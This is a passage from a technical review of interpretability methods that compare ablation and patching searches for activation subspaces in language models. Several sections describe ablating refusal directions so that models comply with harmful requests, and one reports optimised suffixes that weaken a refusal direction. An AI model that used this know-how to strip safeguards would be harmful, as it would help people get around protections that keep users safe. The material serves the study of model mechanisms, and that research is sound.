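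The researchers computed difference-in-means directions from prompts the models consistently refused and prompts they consistently answered. They averaged activations either over the tokens at the end of the prompt or over the whole chain of thought. Ablating these directions increased compliance with harmful requests in all four models, but less reliably than in models without a chain of thought. It also reduced performance on harmless reasoning benchmarks, typically by 5 to 30 per cent of the original score.

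The two studies measured reliability differently, so their results aren't directly comparable. Arditi and colleagues checked for stock phrases and unsafe content, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues scored how specific and convincing each answer was and gave unfinished answers a zero. A model that stopped refusing but answered vaguely would score poorly on the second measure. But stricter scoring can't explain the loss on harmless benchmarks, which is much larger than the changes of at most 1.5 points in the earlier study. In these models, the extracted directions are more entangled with general reasoning.

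The chain of thought may also carry the refusal. If a model writes that a request breaks a rule, it can attend to that sentence at every later token. Ablation changes how the model processes the text but leaves the words in place. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

### Asking a question instead of answering

The same two tests apply to behaviours other than refusal. *From Behavior to Mechanism* studied how Llama-3.3 70B responds to mildly awkward requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The model answered more than half of them and otherwise asked a clarifying question, which the study labels "derail".

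Here the researcher used the difference in means at layer 40, in the middle of the range where a probe predicted the behaviour best, and did not select the direction for passing both tests. In the ablation test described earlier, the number of clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the fitting and test prompts were swapped.

For the other test, the researcher added the direction at layer 40 with different strengths. A negative strength means subtraction.

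| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions (%) | 0 | 4 | 16 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 86 |

The rate rises steadily with the strength, which is good evidence that the direction influences the behaviour. The often-quoted change from 0 to 86 per cent compares subtraction with addition, but addition raised the rate by only 46 percentage points from that of the unedited model. This increase required a vector about as long as the typical activation at that layer, which has a length of 12.1. A vector a quarter as long raised the rate by only 10 points.

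Both tests therefore support this direction, but neither effect is complete. After ablation, 18 per cent of the first group of responses were still clarifying questions, close to the 16 per cent after subtracting 3. Subtracting 12 eliminated them, but this doesn't show that the direction is fully necessary. Like addition, subtraction keeps pushing after the original signal is gone, so it can suppress a behaviour that would have survived the signal's removal.

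## Measuring how far two subspaces agree

A removal search and a patching search on the same layer produce two subspaces, whose similarity then has to be measured. If each subspace is a single direction, one angle is enough, ranging from 0 degrees when they lie on the same line to 90 degrees when they are perpendicular. Larger subspaces need several angles, because two planes can share one direction while their remaining directions are perpendicular.

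### Principal angles

Let the m orthonormal columns of a matrix A span one subspace, and let the n orthonormal columns of B span the other. Each entry of AᵀB is the dot product of a column of A with a column of B. These entries depend on which columns the researcher chose to describe each subspace, but the singular values of AᵀB don't. The singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. The largest is the cosine of the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is the cosine for the closest pair among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The number of angles equals the dimension of the smaller subspace.

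For example, suppose the columns of A are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the columns of B are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The four dot products between them are 0.6, 0, 0.8 and 0, so no column of A is within 36 degrees of a column of B. But the matrix of these dot products has singular values 1 and 0, because the planes spanned by the columns share the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and their remaining directions are perpendicular.

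Researchers usually reduce the angles to one number, and the choice matters:

| Principal angles | Mean cosine | Mean squared cosine | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° and 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 90° |
| 45° and 45° | 0.71 | 0.50 | 45° |
| 60° and 60° | 0.50 | 0.25 | 60° |

The mean squared cosine is the easiest measure to compute and interpret. It equals the sum of the squared entries of AᵀB divided by the smaller dimension, here (0.36 + 0.64)/2 = 0.5. For a random unit vector in the smaller subspace, this is the expected share of its squared length that lies in the other subspace. The largest angle shows whether any direction in the smaller subspace lies outside the other.

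Any average can understate how far the two searches agree. With a linear readout, one dimension can account for the whole effect on behaviour, and the search may choose the others arbitrarily. Two 16-dimensional subspaces that share only the important direction have a mean squared cosine of about 0.06 and a largest angle close to 90 degrees. The full list of cosines is worth reporting because it would show one value of 1 and fifteen near 0.

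### The level expected by chance

Suppose B spans a random n-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, and a is any fixed unit vector. We can choose coordinates so that the first n axes span B. The squared coordinates of a sum to 1, and since B has no preferred orientation, each has an expected value of 1/d. The expected share of a inside B is therefore n/d. Averaging over all directions in a smaller subspace doesn't change this, so the expected mean squared cosine is

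max(m, n)/d

For two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional activation space, the squared cosines of the principal angles average about 0.004, while the cosines themselves average about 0.05. A reported overlap of 0.05 is therefore at chance level if the researcher averaged the cosines, but more than ten times chance level if the researcher averaged their squares.

The formula can give a misleadingly high overlap when the two subspaces differ in dimension. If the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger one, every principal angle is 0 and the overlap is 1, even if one has a single dimension and the other has hundreds. Two unrelated subspaces with 360 and 17 of BERT's 768 dimensions, the numbers of dimensions that INLP and LEACE deleted in the part-of-speech experiment, would have an overlap of 0.47. Dividing the sum of squared cosines by each dimension in turn avoids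 this problem and gives the share of each subspace that lies inside the other. For one direction inside a 16-dimensional subspace, the share is 1 for the direction and 0.06 for the subspace.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used principal angles to test whether Llama-3.1 8B adds numbers the same way in different tasks. The model answered questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums. They trained DAS separately on each task to find subspaces for the two inputs and the answer at the last token. In all four tasks the answer became patchable at layer 18, with interchange accuracies of 85 to 98 per cent for subspaces of 8 or 16 dimensions. The mean cosine between the answer subspaces of different tasks rose in layers 16 to 20, far above the value for 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional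 subspaces.

Random subspaces of the whole activation are a lenient baseline here, because the researchers started each search inside the principal components that explained at least 90 per cent of the variance in the training activations. If two searches stayed within the same 100 components, unrelated 16-dimensional subspaces would have a mean squared cosine of 0.16 instead of 0.004. A stricter baseline would use random subspaces of those components, or subspaces found by training DAS on an unrelated variable in the same layer.

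### How well a search agrees with itself

An overlap of 0.4 is far above chance, but it may be low or high for two searches for the same thing. A researcher can find out by running each search several times and measuring how much its results overlap. Changing the random seed shows whether the loss has several equally good solutions, and changing the training data shows how much the result depends on particular examples. In the study of clarifying questions in Llama-3.3 70B, swapping the fitting and test prompts provided a limited check of this kind.

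There is good reason to expect several solutions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could enumerate the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers tried every way of matching groups of neurons to the simpler logic gates that made up two candidate algorithms. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, after discarding those that a more inclusive match already covered. Each algorithm had perfect matches in several places.

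In a larger set of networks, fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one such match. The median number rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, and it fell when a network had to compute several functions at once. These networks are tiny, and the matches assign whole neurons and ranges of values instead of rotated subspaces, so the counts don't apply to DAS in a language model. The results still show that more than one location can have a perfect patching score. If repeated patching searches return different subspaces, we can learn little about the two objectives from a difference between a patching search and a removal search.

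An overlap between two subspaces can look different once we know how closely each subspace matches its own re-estimate. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, estimated a two-dimensional subspace for each of five categories of request that a model should refuse, such as harmful, sexual or deceptive ones. They compared activations under prompts telling the model to comply with activations under prompts telling it to refuse, removed the two directions most closely related to the decision, and kept the top two principal components of what remained. They then repeated the procedure on resampled training prompts. The table gives the mean squared cosines.

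| Model | Same category, resampled prompts | Different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Sharma and colleagues call the subspaces stable because the values in the middle column are at least 700 times those for random subspaces. But in Llama and Mistral, estimates of one category's subspace overlapped with each other hardly more than with those of other categories. The two columns aren't fully comparable, since one comes from a single layer and the other is an average over the last 12. Even so, an overlap of 0.33 between two categories in Mistral can't show that they have different subspaces. They also note that the leading components have similar variances. This would explain the instability, because resampling can then change which two components rank highest.

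For single directions, a researcher can correct for this kind of noise. Suppose each search returns its ideal direction plus independent noise spread over many dimensions. If two runs of the removal search have a cosine of r₁ with each other, and two runs of the patching search have a cosine of r₂, then

observed cosine between the searches = true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

With r₁ = 0.7, r₂ = 0.6 and an observed cosine of 0.6, the true cosine is 0.93. The directions the searches found are 53 degrees apart, but their ideal directions are only 22 degrees apart. The correction assumes that each search has one ideal direction, so it fails when the loss has several separate solutions.

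### The same information at different angles

Even an exact angle between two subspaces doesn't show whether they carry the same information. In Jiang's network that writes a variable twice, as h = (y, y), the two coordinates are perpendicular but always have the same value. To detect this, a researcher has to compare the activations after projecting them onto each subspace. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common way to do so. Let X and Y hold the two sets of projected activations, with one row per input and each column's mean subtracted. Linear CKA is

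‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is high when inputs that are similar in one subspace are also similar in the other. For two single directions it equals the squared correlation between the components, so it is 1 for the two copies of y.

Conversely, two directions can be separated by a small angle and have a low CKA. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 100. Tilting a direction by 10 degrees from the first coordinate towards the second makes the second account for most of the variance along that direction. The CKA between the components along the original and tilted directions is only 0.003.

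Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, found that principal angles and CKA give conflicting results in real models. They trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose, then compared the subspaces spanned by the probes' weights. The mean principal angle was between 60 and 80 degrees in the middle layers and rose to nearly 90 degrees in later ones, close to the 88.7 degrees of random subspaces. CKA stayed between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces.

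Park and colleagues conclude that the model carries the two signals along different directions in the same residual stream. Part of the high CKA comes simply from overlap in the labels. Llama-3.1 8B chose the correct option on 57 per cent of TruthfulQA questions, so both probes had the same label to predict on more than half of them. This overlap can make the two signals correlate across inputs even if the model represents them separately.

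An intervention gives firmer evidence about what the model uses. At six layers, the researchers adjusted the activation's coordinates in the prediction subspace to follow its coordinates in the knowledge subspace, and Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7 to 73.5 per cent. Later layers therefore respond to the prediction subspace. The experiment doesn't test whether they also respond to the knowledge subspace, because the researchers read from it without changing it.

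### Holding a concept and leaving none behind

Naowarat and colleagues compared subspaces by what a probe can decode from them. They define retention as a probe's accuracy inside the subspace, and leakage as its accuracy on the activation after the subspace is removed. A subspace contains a concept well if retention is high and leakage is low. To test whether a second concept is entangled with the first, they also measured a probe's errors on the second concept. If the two are not entangled, these errors should be high inside the subspace and stay low after it is removed.

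For gender in BERT's activations on short biographies, the subspace spanned by a logistic-regression probe's weights and the LEACE subspace both had a retention of 99.3 per cent. Leakage was 98.7 per cent for the probe's subspace and 58.6 per cent for LEACE. Always guessing the more common gender would score 53.5 per cent. Both subspaces therefore hold gender, but only removing the LEACE subspace makes it hard to decode. Retention and leakage resemble sufficiency and necessity, although they measure what a new probe can decode rather than what BERT does. The study did not include DAS.

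Removing a concept more thoroughly can also damage other information. For the 28 professions in the biographies, removing the LEACE subspace reduced leakage to 30.0 per cent, the level of guessing, while removing the probe's subspace left it at 63.8 per cent. But removing the LEACE subspace also raised errors on gender from about 1 to 15 per cent, and removing the probe's subspace had no such effect.

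The study's speech results show that principal angles can miss differences between some edits. LEACE measures an activation along one set of directions and subtracts along another (Σ⁻¹δ and δ, respectively, in the two-class formula given earlier), whereas an orthogonal projection uses the same directions for both. Naowarat and colleagues tested an orthogonal projection onto the subspace spanned by the covariances between activations and labels. It follows from the definitions that LEACE subtracts within this same subspace, so every principal angle between the two subspaces is 0.

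In HuBERT, a speech model, LEACE and an orthogonal projection left speaker identity equally decodable after removal, with a leakage of 54.4 per cent. But retention was 48.9 per cent for LEACE and only 18.0 per cent for the orthogonal projection, because the two methods measure the activation along different directions. For an edit like LEACE, a researcher needs to compare both the directions along which it measures the activation and the directions it changes. DAS and directional ablation use orthogonal projections, so one set of angles is enough for them.

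### Perpendicular directions that affect each other

If two directions r and v are perpendicular, ablating v leaves the activation's component along r unchanged:

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x

This holds only at the layer where the ablation happens. A later layer can read v and write along r, so ablating v may still change r further on. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested this in Gemma 2 2B with the difference-in-means refusal direction and a second refusal direction, which they found by gradient descent and kept perpendicular to the first. On 128 harmful instructions, they recorded the cosine between the last token's activation and each direction, with and without the other direction ablated. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. A principal angle of 90 degrees at one layer is therefore no evidence that two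 directions belong to separate mechanisms.

Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer examined. They added a penalty for such changes to their search and found several refusal directions that barely affected one another. Ablating any one of them made the model comply with harmful requests more often than ablating random vectors did, but each successive direction was less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four of them together worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction, which suggests that they are not just copies of one signal.

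The criterion covers only how strongly the activation expresses each direction, not how the model uses it. Two independent directions may still feed the same later component, which might need both or accept either. The researchers also checked that inputs can change the activation along the first of the new directions, since a search might return a direction that inputs don't affect. They optimised meaningless suffixes that weakened this direction when added to harmful requests, and 36 per cent of the attacks succeeded. This shows that text can move the activation along the direction. It is weaker evidence that the movement caused the model to comply, because the optimisation also rewarded suffixes that made the model start with an affirmative answer.

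Overlap is symmetric, so it also can't explain effects that run mainly one way. Sharma and colleagues ablated each category's subspace and measured how the log-probability of "refuse", relative to "comply", changed on the other categories. With prompts from existing jailbreak datasets, ablating Gemma's subspace for sexual content lowered this margin by 3.74 on requests for disinformation, while ablating the subspace for disinformation raised it by 0.58 on requests for sexual content. The two subspaces had an overlap of only 0.02.

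The researchers measured overlap after removing the directions related to the decision, but they ablated subspaces that still contained those directions. A shared decision signal could therefore produce a large effect without increasing the measured overlap, which makes the contrast less surprising. In their main dataset, the correlation between overlap and the size of the effect was 0.43 in Llama, 0.16 in Gemma and 0.21 in Mistral.

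### Swapping the tests

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, similarly argues against relying on correlational measures such as CKA to compare different networks, because they can respond to variation that has no effect on behaviour. Grant instead learns a rotation for each network, copies selected coordinates from one network into the other, and tests whether the receiving network behaves as predicted. The copying has to work in both directions, because a map that works in only one may depend on parts of the activation that the source network does not use.

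Feucht and colleagues tested their overlapping subspaces in this way within one model. They patched from ordinary sums into questions about months, so a patch from "6+8=" should produce "February", the month that 14 stands for. At layer 18 the model gave the predicted answer about as often as it answers such questions correctly without a patch. Patching from months into sums produced the predicted number more than 60 per cent of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. These results are better evidence of a shared mechanism than the angles are. But each patch covered the union of the two tasks' subspaces, so the results don't show that either subspace alone would have been enough.

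The equivalent check for a removal search and a patching search is to swap their tests, ablating the subspace that the patching search found and patching the subspace that the removal search found, both on held-out inputs. None of the studies above does this or measures the angle between an ablation-trained and a patch-trained subspace for the same behaviour. The toy networks discussed earlier suggest how to read the four possible results, assuming that each subspace passes the test it was trained on.

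| Ablating the patch-trained subspace | Patching the ablation-trained subspace | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the behaviour | Produces the behaviour | Both subspaces contain what the two tests require |
| Stops the behaviour | Doesn't produce it | The removal search found only one of several jointly required carriers, or a direction whose ablation does extra damage |
| Doesn't stop it | Produces the behaviour | The patching search found only one of several redundant carriers |
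| Doesn't stop it | Doesn't produce it | The searches found different carriers, or at least one found an artefact |

The AND network gives the result in the second row. Ablating the direction at 32.5 degrees, which the patching search selects for one pair, lowers the score on (1, 1) to −1.57 and changes the answer to "false". Patching the removal search's direction fails on that pair, as shown earlier. When different inputs use different coordinates, the "either" rule gives the result in the third row, because the removal search must include the whole plane, while a patching search can stop at one coordinate.

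Even if an ablation search and a patching search each find a subspace the model uses, each subspace can fail the other search's test. Suppose a behaviour needs a coordinate c, which has the same value on every input, and at least one of two duplicate coordinates, a and b. Setting c to zero stops the behaviour, but patching c changes nothing. Patching a produces the behaviour, but ablating a doesn't stop it because b remains.

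Passing both swapped tests is not conclusive either. The composite direction in the three-unit network passes ablation and patching, although it mixes a disconnected unit with a dormant one. A large subspace also passes a patching test more easily than a small one, because patching it copies more of the source, so the two subspaces should have the same dimension. A pass-or-fail result can hide a difference, as with the two directions 36 degrees apart in the earlier two-dimensional example, so researchers should also report the size of each effect.

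## Objectives that demand both removal and transfer

A search can demand both properties at once by applying both interventions to the same subspace and adding their losses. In the notation of the removal loss, with M_P(b ← s) for the model's output on the base b when the subspace takes its values from the source s, the joint search minimises

L(P) = λ₁ E_behaviour[B(M_P(x))] + λ₂ E_pairs[C(M_P(b ← s))] + λ₃ E_other[KL(M_P(x) ‖ M(x))]

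The first and third terms are the removal and retain terms described earlier, and the second is the transfer loss, where C is the cross-entropy that DAS uses. Some implementations use activation addition instead of patching in the second term, which makes it an induction loss.

A subspace with more than one dimension can have a low joint loss even if no single direction in it both stops the behaviour when ablated and produces it when patched. Suppose ablating v₁ stops the behaviour but patching it does nothing, while patching v₂ produces the behaviour but ablating it does nothing. Ablating the plane that contains both directions will usually still stop the behaviour, and patching that plane will usually still produce it, so the plane scores well on both terms of the loss.

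### Weighted sums and hard constraints

The weights set how much of one property the search gives up to gain more of the other. A researcher can instead set a minimum for each property and accept only subspaces that reach both. The earlier two-dimensional example shows how much this choice matters. There h⁺ = (1, 3) produces the behaviour, h⁻ = (−1, 3) doesn't, and the score is the first coordinate. For a direction at angle θ from the readout direction (1, 0), towards h⁺:

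- Zero ablation lowers the score of h⁺ by (cos θ + 3 sin θ) cos θ.
- Patching raises the score of h⁻ by 2 cos² θ.

With equal weights, the sum is (3 cos θ + 3 sin θ) cos θ. This equals the effect in a single search with the vector h⁺ + d = (3, 3), which lies 45 degrees from the readout direction. The best direction bisects the angle between the two, so the joint search selects the direction at 22.5 degrees.

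| Objective | Angle from readout | Drop after ablation | Gain after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drop | 35.8° | 2.08 | 1.32 |
| Largest equal-weight sum | 22.5° | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| Largest drop with a gain of at least 1.8 | 18.4° | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Gain of 2 and drop of at least 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Copying the whole activation gives a gain of 2, so the equal-weight sum loses about 15 per cent of the transfer. The drop is larger, but the extra comes from the constant second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the behaviour. Increasing the weight on transfer brings the direction closer to (1, 0) but never all the way, and it is still 5 degrees away when transfer has eight times the weight of removal. Replacing the raw effects with cross-entropy losses changes little, since equal weights then select a direction at about 21.5 degrees.

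Requiring a gain of 2 leaves only (1, 0), where the drop is exactly 1. Hard constraints can also conflict. No direction here has a gain of at least 1.8 and a drop of at least 2, so a search with those constraints has no solution. The failed search reveals the conflict, which a weighted sum can hide because it always has a best direction.

When the reference value is the mean activation, both searches select (1, 0), as shown earlier, so the joint search also selects it for any choice of weights. With zero ablation, no finite weight on transfer makes the joint search select (1, 0).

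### Refusal direction optimisation

Wollschläger and colleagues implemented a joint loss for a single direction and called the method refusal direction optimisation. Arditi and colleagues had used both tests to choose from a list of candidates, but here gradient descent adjusts the direction itself. The loss has three terms:

| Term | Inputs | Intervention | Desired result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
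| Removal | Harmful instructions | Ablation at every layer | The model answers | 1.0 |
| Induction | Harmless instructions | Addition at one layer | The model refuses | 0.2 |
| Retain | Harmless instructions | Ablation at every layer | The output doesn't change | 1.0 |

The first two terms are cross-entropies with a target response, and the third is a KL divergence. After each gradient step, the researchers rescaled the direction to length 1. For addition, they multiplied it by the length of the difference-in-means vector, so the search couldn't lower the induction loss just by making the vector longer. After training converged, they applied Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure to the directions from the last 20 steps.

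Ablating the optimised direction stopped refusals about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction, and adding the optimised direction induced refusal slightly better in most of the models. The clearest improvement was in side effects. The table gives accuracy on TruthfulQA, the benchmark on which ablating the difference-in-means direction had lowered accuracy most.

| Model | Unmodified | Difference in means ablated | Optimised direction ablated |
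|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The optimised direction reduced the loss of accuracy by 40 per cent on average. The loss fell from 8.3 to 4.4 points in Gemma 2 9B but hardly changed in Qwen2.5 3B. This improvement probably comes more from the retain term than from combining removal with induction, because the difference-in-means calculation includes no penalty for side effects. In Qwen2.5 3B, increasing the retain weight to 4 reduced side effects across four benchmarks and only slightly weakened removal. Above 4, ablating the resulting direction became much less effective at stopping refusals.

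Another experiment tested the combination more directly by varying the removal and induction weights in Llama 3 8B while keeping their sum at 1. When both weights were between 0.2 and 0.8, ablating the direction stopped refusals with a success rate above 80 per cent. The rate fell to about 20 per cent when training included the induction term but no removal term. A direction that is good at inducing refusal can thus be poor at removing it, even in the same model and at the same layer.

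This failure can occur because cross-entropy has almost no gradient once refusal is nearly certain. The search can therefore stop at a direction that is poorly aligned with the readout direction w but works because the added vector is long. It can also find a direction along which harmful instructions have almost no component, so ablation removes almost nothing. A simple linear readout doesn't predict this failure, because w would be the best direction for addition and ablating it would bring the linear score to zero.

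The experiment doesn't show how a patching search would compare, because the second term uses addition rather than patching. In the two-dimensional example, adding a vector of length 2 raises the score by 2 cos θ, while patching raises it by 2 cos² θ. Addition is less sensitive to a tilt away from the readout direction, so an equal-weight sum of removal and addition selects 27 degrees instead of 22.5. At that angle, addition raises the score by 1.78, but patching raises it by only 1.58.

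### From one direction to a cone

Wollschläger and colleagues extended the search to cones. A cone contains every nonzero combination of several perpendicular basis directions with non-negative coefficients. At each step, they computed the three losses for the basis directions and for random directions inside the cone, then made the basis directions perpendicular again and rescaled each to length 1. Because every direction has to pass both tests on its own, this search can't assign removal to one direction and induction to another.

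A full subspace couldn't meet this demand with a linear readout. Every plane contains a direction perpendicular to the readout vector w, and adding or ablating that direction doesn't change the score. Reversing a direction also reverses the effect of adding it, but doesn't change the effect of ablating it. The non-negative coefficients avoid both problems if every basis direction has a positive component along w.

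The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone, and the least effective ones became worse at removing refusal as the cone's dimension increased. In the Qwen family, this decline was faster in smaller models. Adding the directions still worked in almost all cases, even for the larger cones.

A single linear readout can produce a five-dimensional cone, so such a cone needn't involve five mechanisms. Let φ be the angle between the readout direction w and the activation h, and let e be the unit vector that bisects it. Ablating e lowers the score by ½|h||w|(1 + cos φ). Five perpendicular unit vectors can each have a component of 1/√5 along e, with the rest perpendicular to both w and h. Ablating any one of them lowers the score by one fifth as much as ablating e. The original score is |h||w| cos φ, so ablating one of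 these vectors is enough to reduce it to zero if cos φ is at most 1/9, which means φ is at least about 84 degrees.

Every other direction in the cone has a larger component along e, so ablating it also works, and adding it raises the score. Angles this large are plausible in a space of thousands of dimensions, especially if activations have a large constant part. The example also explains why addition succeeds more than ablation, because each of the five directions has 45 per cent of e's effect when added but only 20 per cent when ablated. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for separate mechanisms using the stricter criterion of representational independence, and don't treat the perpendicular basis as proof of them.

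*From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of loss to judgements of fact. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Adding a direction should make it answer "Yes" to false statements, and ablating the direction should make it answer "No" to true ones. The retain term covered 30-token responses to general instructions.

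In Qwen2.5 7B, ablating directions from cones of one to five dimensions always switched the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate was 100 per cent for two dimensions but fell to 54 per cent for three and 27 per cent for five.

However, a direction that controls the word "Yes" would satisfy the first two terms without representing truth. The retain term would do little to exclude it, because few general instructions call for a yes-or-no answer. Asking whether each statement is false would distinguish a truth direction from a "Yes" direction, since the correct answer for a true statement would then be "No".

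### Changing one attribute without changing the others

A joint objective can also combine two requirements for patching. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of entities with several attributes, such as cities with a country, language and continent. Patching the continent subspace from Tokyo into prompts about Paris should change the completion of "Paris is in the continent of" to "Asia" but leave the completion of "People in Paris speak" as "French". The cause score is the share of patches that change the target attribute as predicted, and the isolation score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged.

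Standard DAS trains only for cause. Huang and colleagues' multi-task DAS adds an isolation loss, averaged over the other attributes:

L = L_cause + mean(L_isolation)

Both losses are cross-entropies computed after a patch. Isolation plays a similar role to the retain term, but it is a stricter test than unrelated text because the other attributes belong to the same entity and the source supplies plausible wrong values for them.

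The benchmark's overall score is the average of cause and isolation. For Llama 2 7B, adding the isolation loss raised it from 56.5 to 60.1 per cent on new entities, and from 57.3 to 65.6 per cent on new prompt templates. These scores are less impressive than they look because, on questions the model normally answers correctly, a patch that changes nothing would average about 50, with close to 0 for cause and 100 for isolation. Replacing the whole activation scored only about 40. Larger subspaces generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score, so the average may not show which property a method achieved.

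Multi-task DAS largely separated continent from language, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. The other supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs. This could mean that the model stores these attributes together, but it may also be wrong to require isolation for some pairs. If a model derives a city's language from its country, changing the country should change the language too.

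RAVEL does not measure necessity or the effect of ablation. An attribute could score perfectly on cause and isolation and still survive ablation because the model has a duplicate of it elsewhere.

### One vector for steering and suppression

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained a single vector to introduce a concept into a model's responses when added and to keep it out when ablated. Each training example had an instruction and two responses, one with the concept and one without. The loss, which they call Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), compares how probable the model finds these responses:

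L = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

Here σ is the sigmoid function. Δ⁺ measures how strongly the model, after addition, prefers the response with the concept, and Δ⁻ measures how strongly the model, after ablation, prefers the other response. Both use the average log-probability per token, with extra weight on the preferred response if it is unlikely under the unmodified model. The objective has no retain term.

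The ablation is one-sided. For a unit vector v, it is

x′ = x − max(0, v·x)v

so it removes a positive component along v but leaves a negative one in place. An earlier method, BiPO, treats the two aims symmetrically by adding the vector for one and subtracting it for the other.

Wu and colleagues used ablation to train the RePS vector but measured suppression by subtracting it, so their results don't show that it passes an ablation test. They compared it with a vector trained only to make responses with the concept more likely. On a scale from 0 to 2, the RePS vector scored 1.04 for suppression in Gemma 3 12B and 1.03 in Gemma 3 27B, while the other vector scored 0.91 and 0.94. In the smaller Gemma 2 models, the RePS vector did slightly worse.

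With a linear readout, the same direction, w, is best for both addition and subtraction, so a vector trained only for steering could be expected to suppress well when subtracted. RePS scores better in the larger models, but this may have nothing to do with training for suppression, because RePS also compares two responses while the other objective uses only one.

### Ablation and patching on the same subspace

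None of the published methods described above trains a subspace on both ablation and patching from another input. Researchers have applied both interventions to the same subspace, but to test it after finding it by another method. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such tests on Llama-3.1 70B, with random subspaces of the same dimension as controls. It also tests sufficiency by isolating the subspace, which is a stricter test than patching because patching leaves the rest of the base activation available to later layers.

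*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a score that a joint search could use. For each example, it records whether replacing selected components of a vision-language model's activation disrupts the answer, and whether restoring them recovers it. The joint rate is the share of examples that pass both tests. The separate pass rates don't determine this share. If 80 per cent of examples pass each test, between 60 and 80 per cent could pass both.

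The two tests may also apply to different stages of a model's development. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that start to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning. Removing a subspace throughout fine-tuning prevented the misbehaviour, whereas removing a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5 per cent. Injecting the subspace into the original model at inference produced the misbehaviour. The removal experiment therefore tests whether the subspace is necessary for the behaviour to develop during fine-tuning, but not whether an already fine-tuned model depends on it to produce the behaviour.

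### Uniqueness, dimension and dormant pathways

More than one direction can pass both tests. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that an objective that targets a fixed effect accepts every direction that produces it. In their example, two activations differ by (1, 0) and the output's gradient is (1, 1). Patching along either (1, 0) or the gradient's direction, (0.71, 0.71), has the same effect as copying the whole activation. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, fixing the ablation and patching effects at values below their maximum typically leaves a 4,093-dimensional family of directions. A retain term narrows this family, but several directions may still do equally well.

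An induction term may constrain the direction even less. Joad and colleagues compared 11 refusal directions and found that adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, even though the directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

A joint objective also does not find the smallest subspace that carries the behaviour. When two directions carry the behaviour on different inputs and either is enough to produce it, transfer requires only one direction, but removal requires ablating the whole plane they span. A joint search limited to one dimension therefore fails the removal test, and a two-dimensional search returns more than transfer requires. The dimension of the result depends on which of the two tests requires more directions.

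Jiang found a large difference of this kind in small networks trained to track parity or the order of three objects. Ablating a single probe direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent. Ablating enough directions to prevent linear decoding reduced it by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of ten settings, while ablating random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9 per cent. In the remaining setting, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to near chance but didn't reduce the network's accuracy. Ablating enough directions to prevent linear decoding therefore doesn't always stop the behaviour.

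Dormant pathways can also satisfy both terms. In the earlier network with hidden activation (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃, the activations and the differences between them all lie along (1, 0, 1). Zero ablation and patching therefore have the same best direction, about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), which is also best for any weighted sum of the two effects. More than half of this vector's length lies along the second unit, which is zero on every normal input.

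Replacing patching with addition makes the problem worse. The composite direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 and the third unit's direction score the same under ablation and patching. But adding a vector of length 1 raises the output by 1.41 along the composite direction and only 1 along the third unit's, so an induction term favours the direction with the dormant part.

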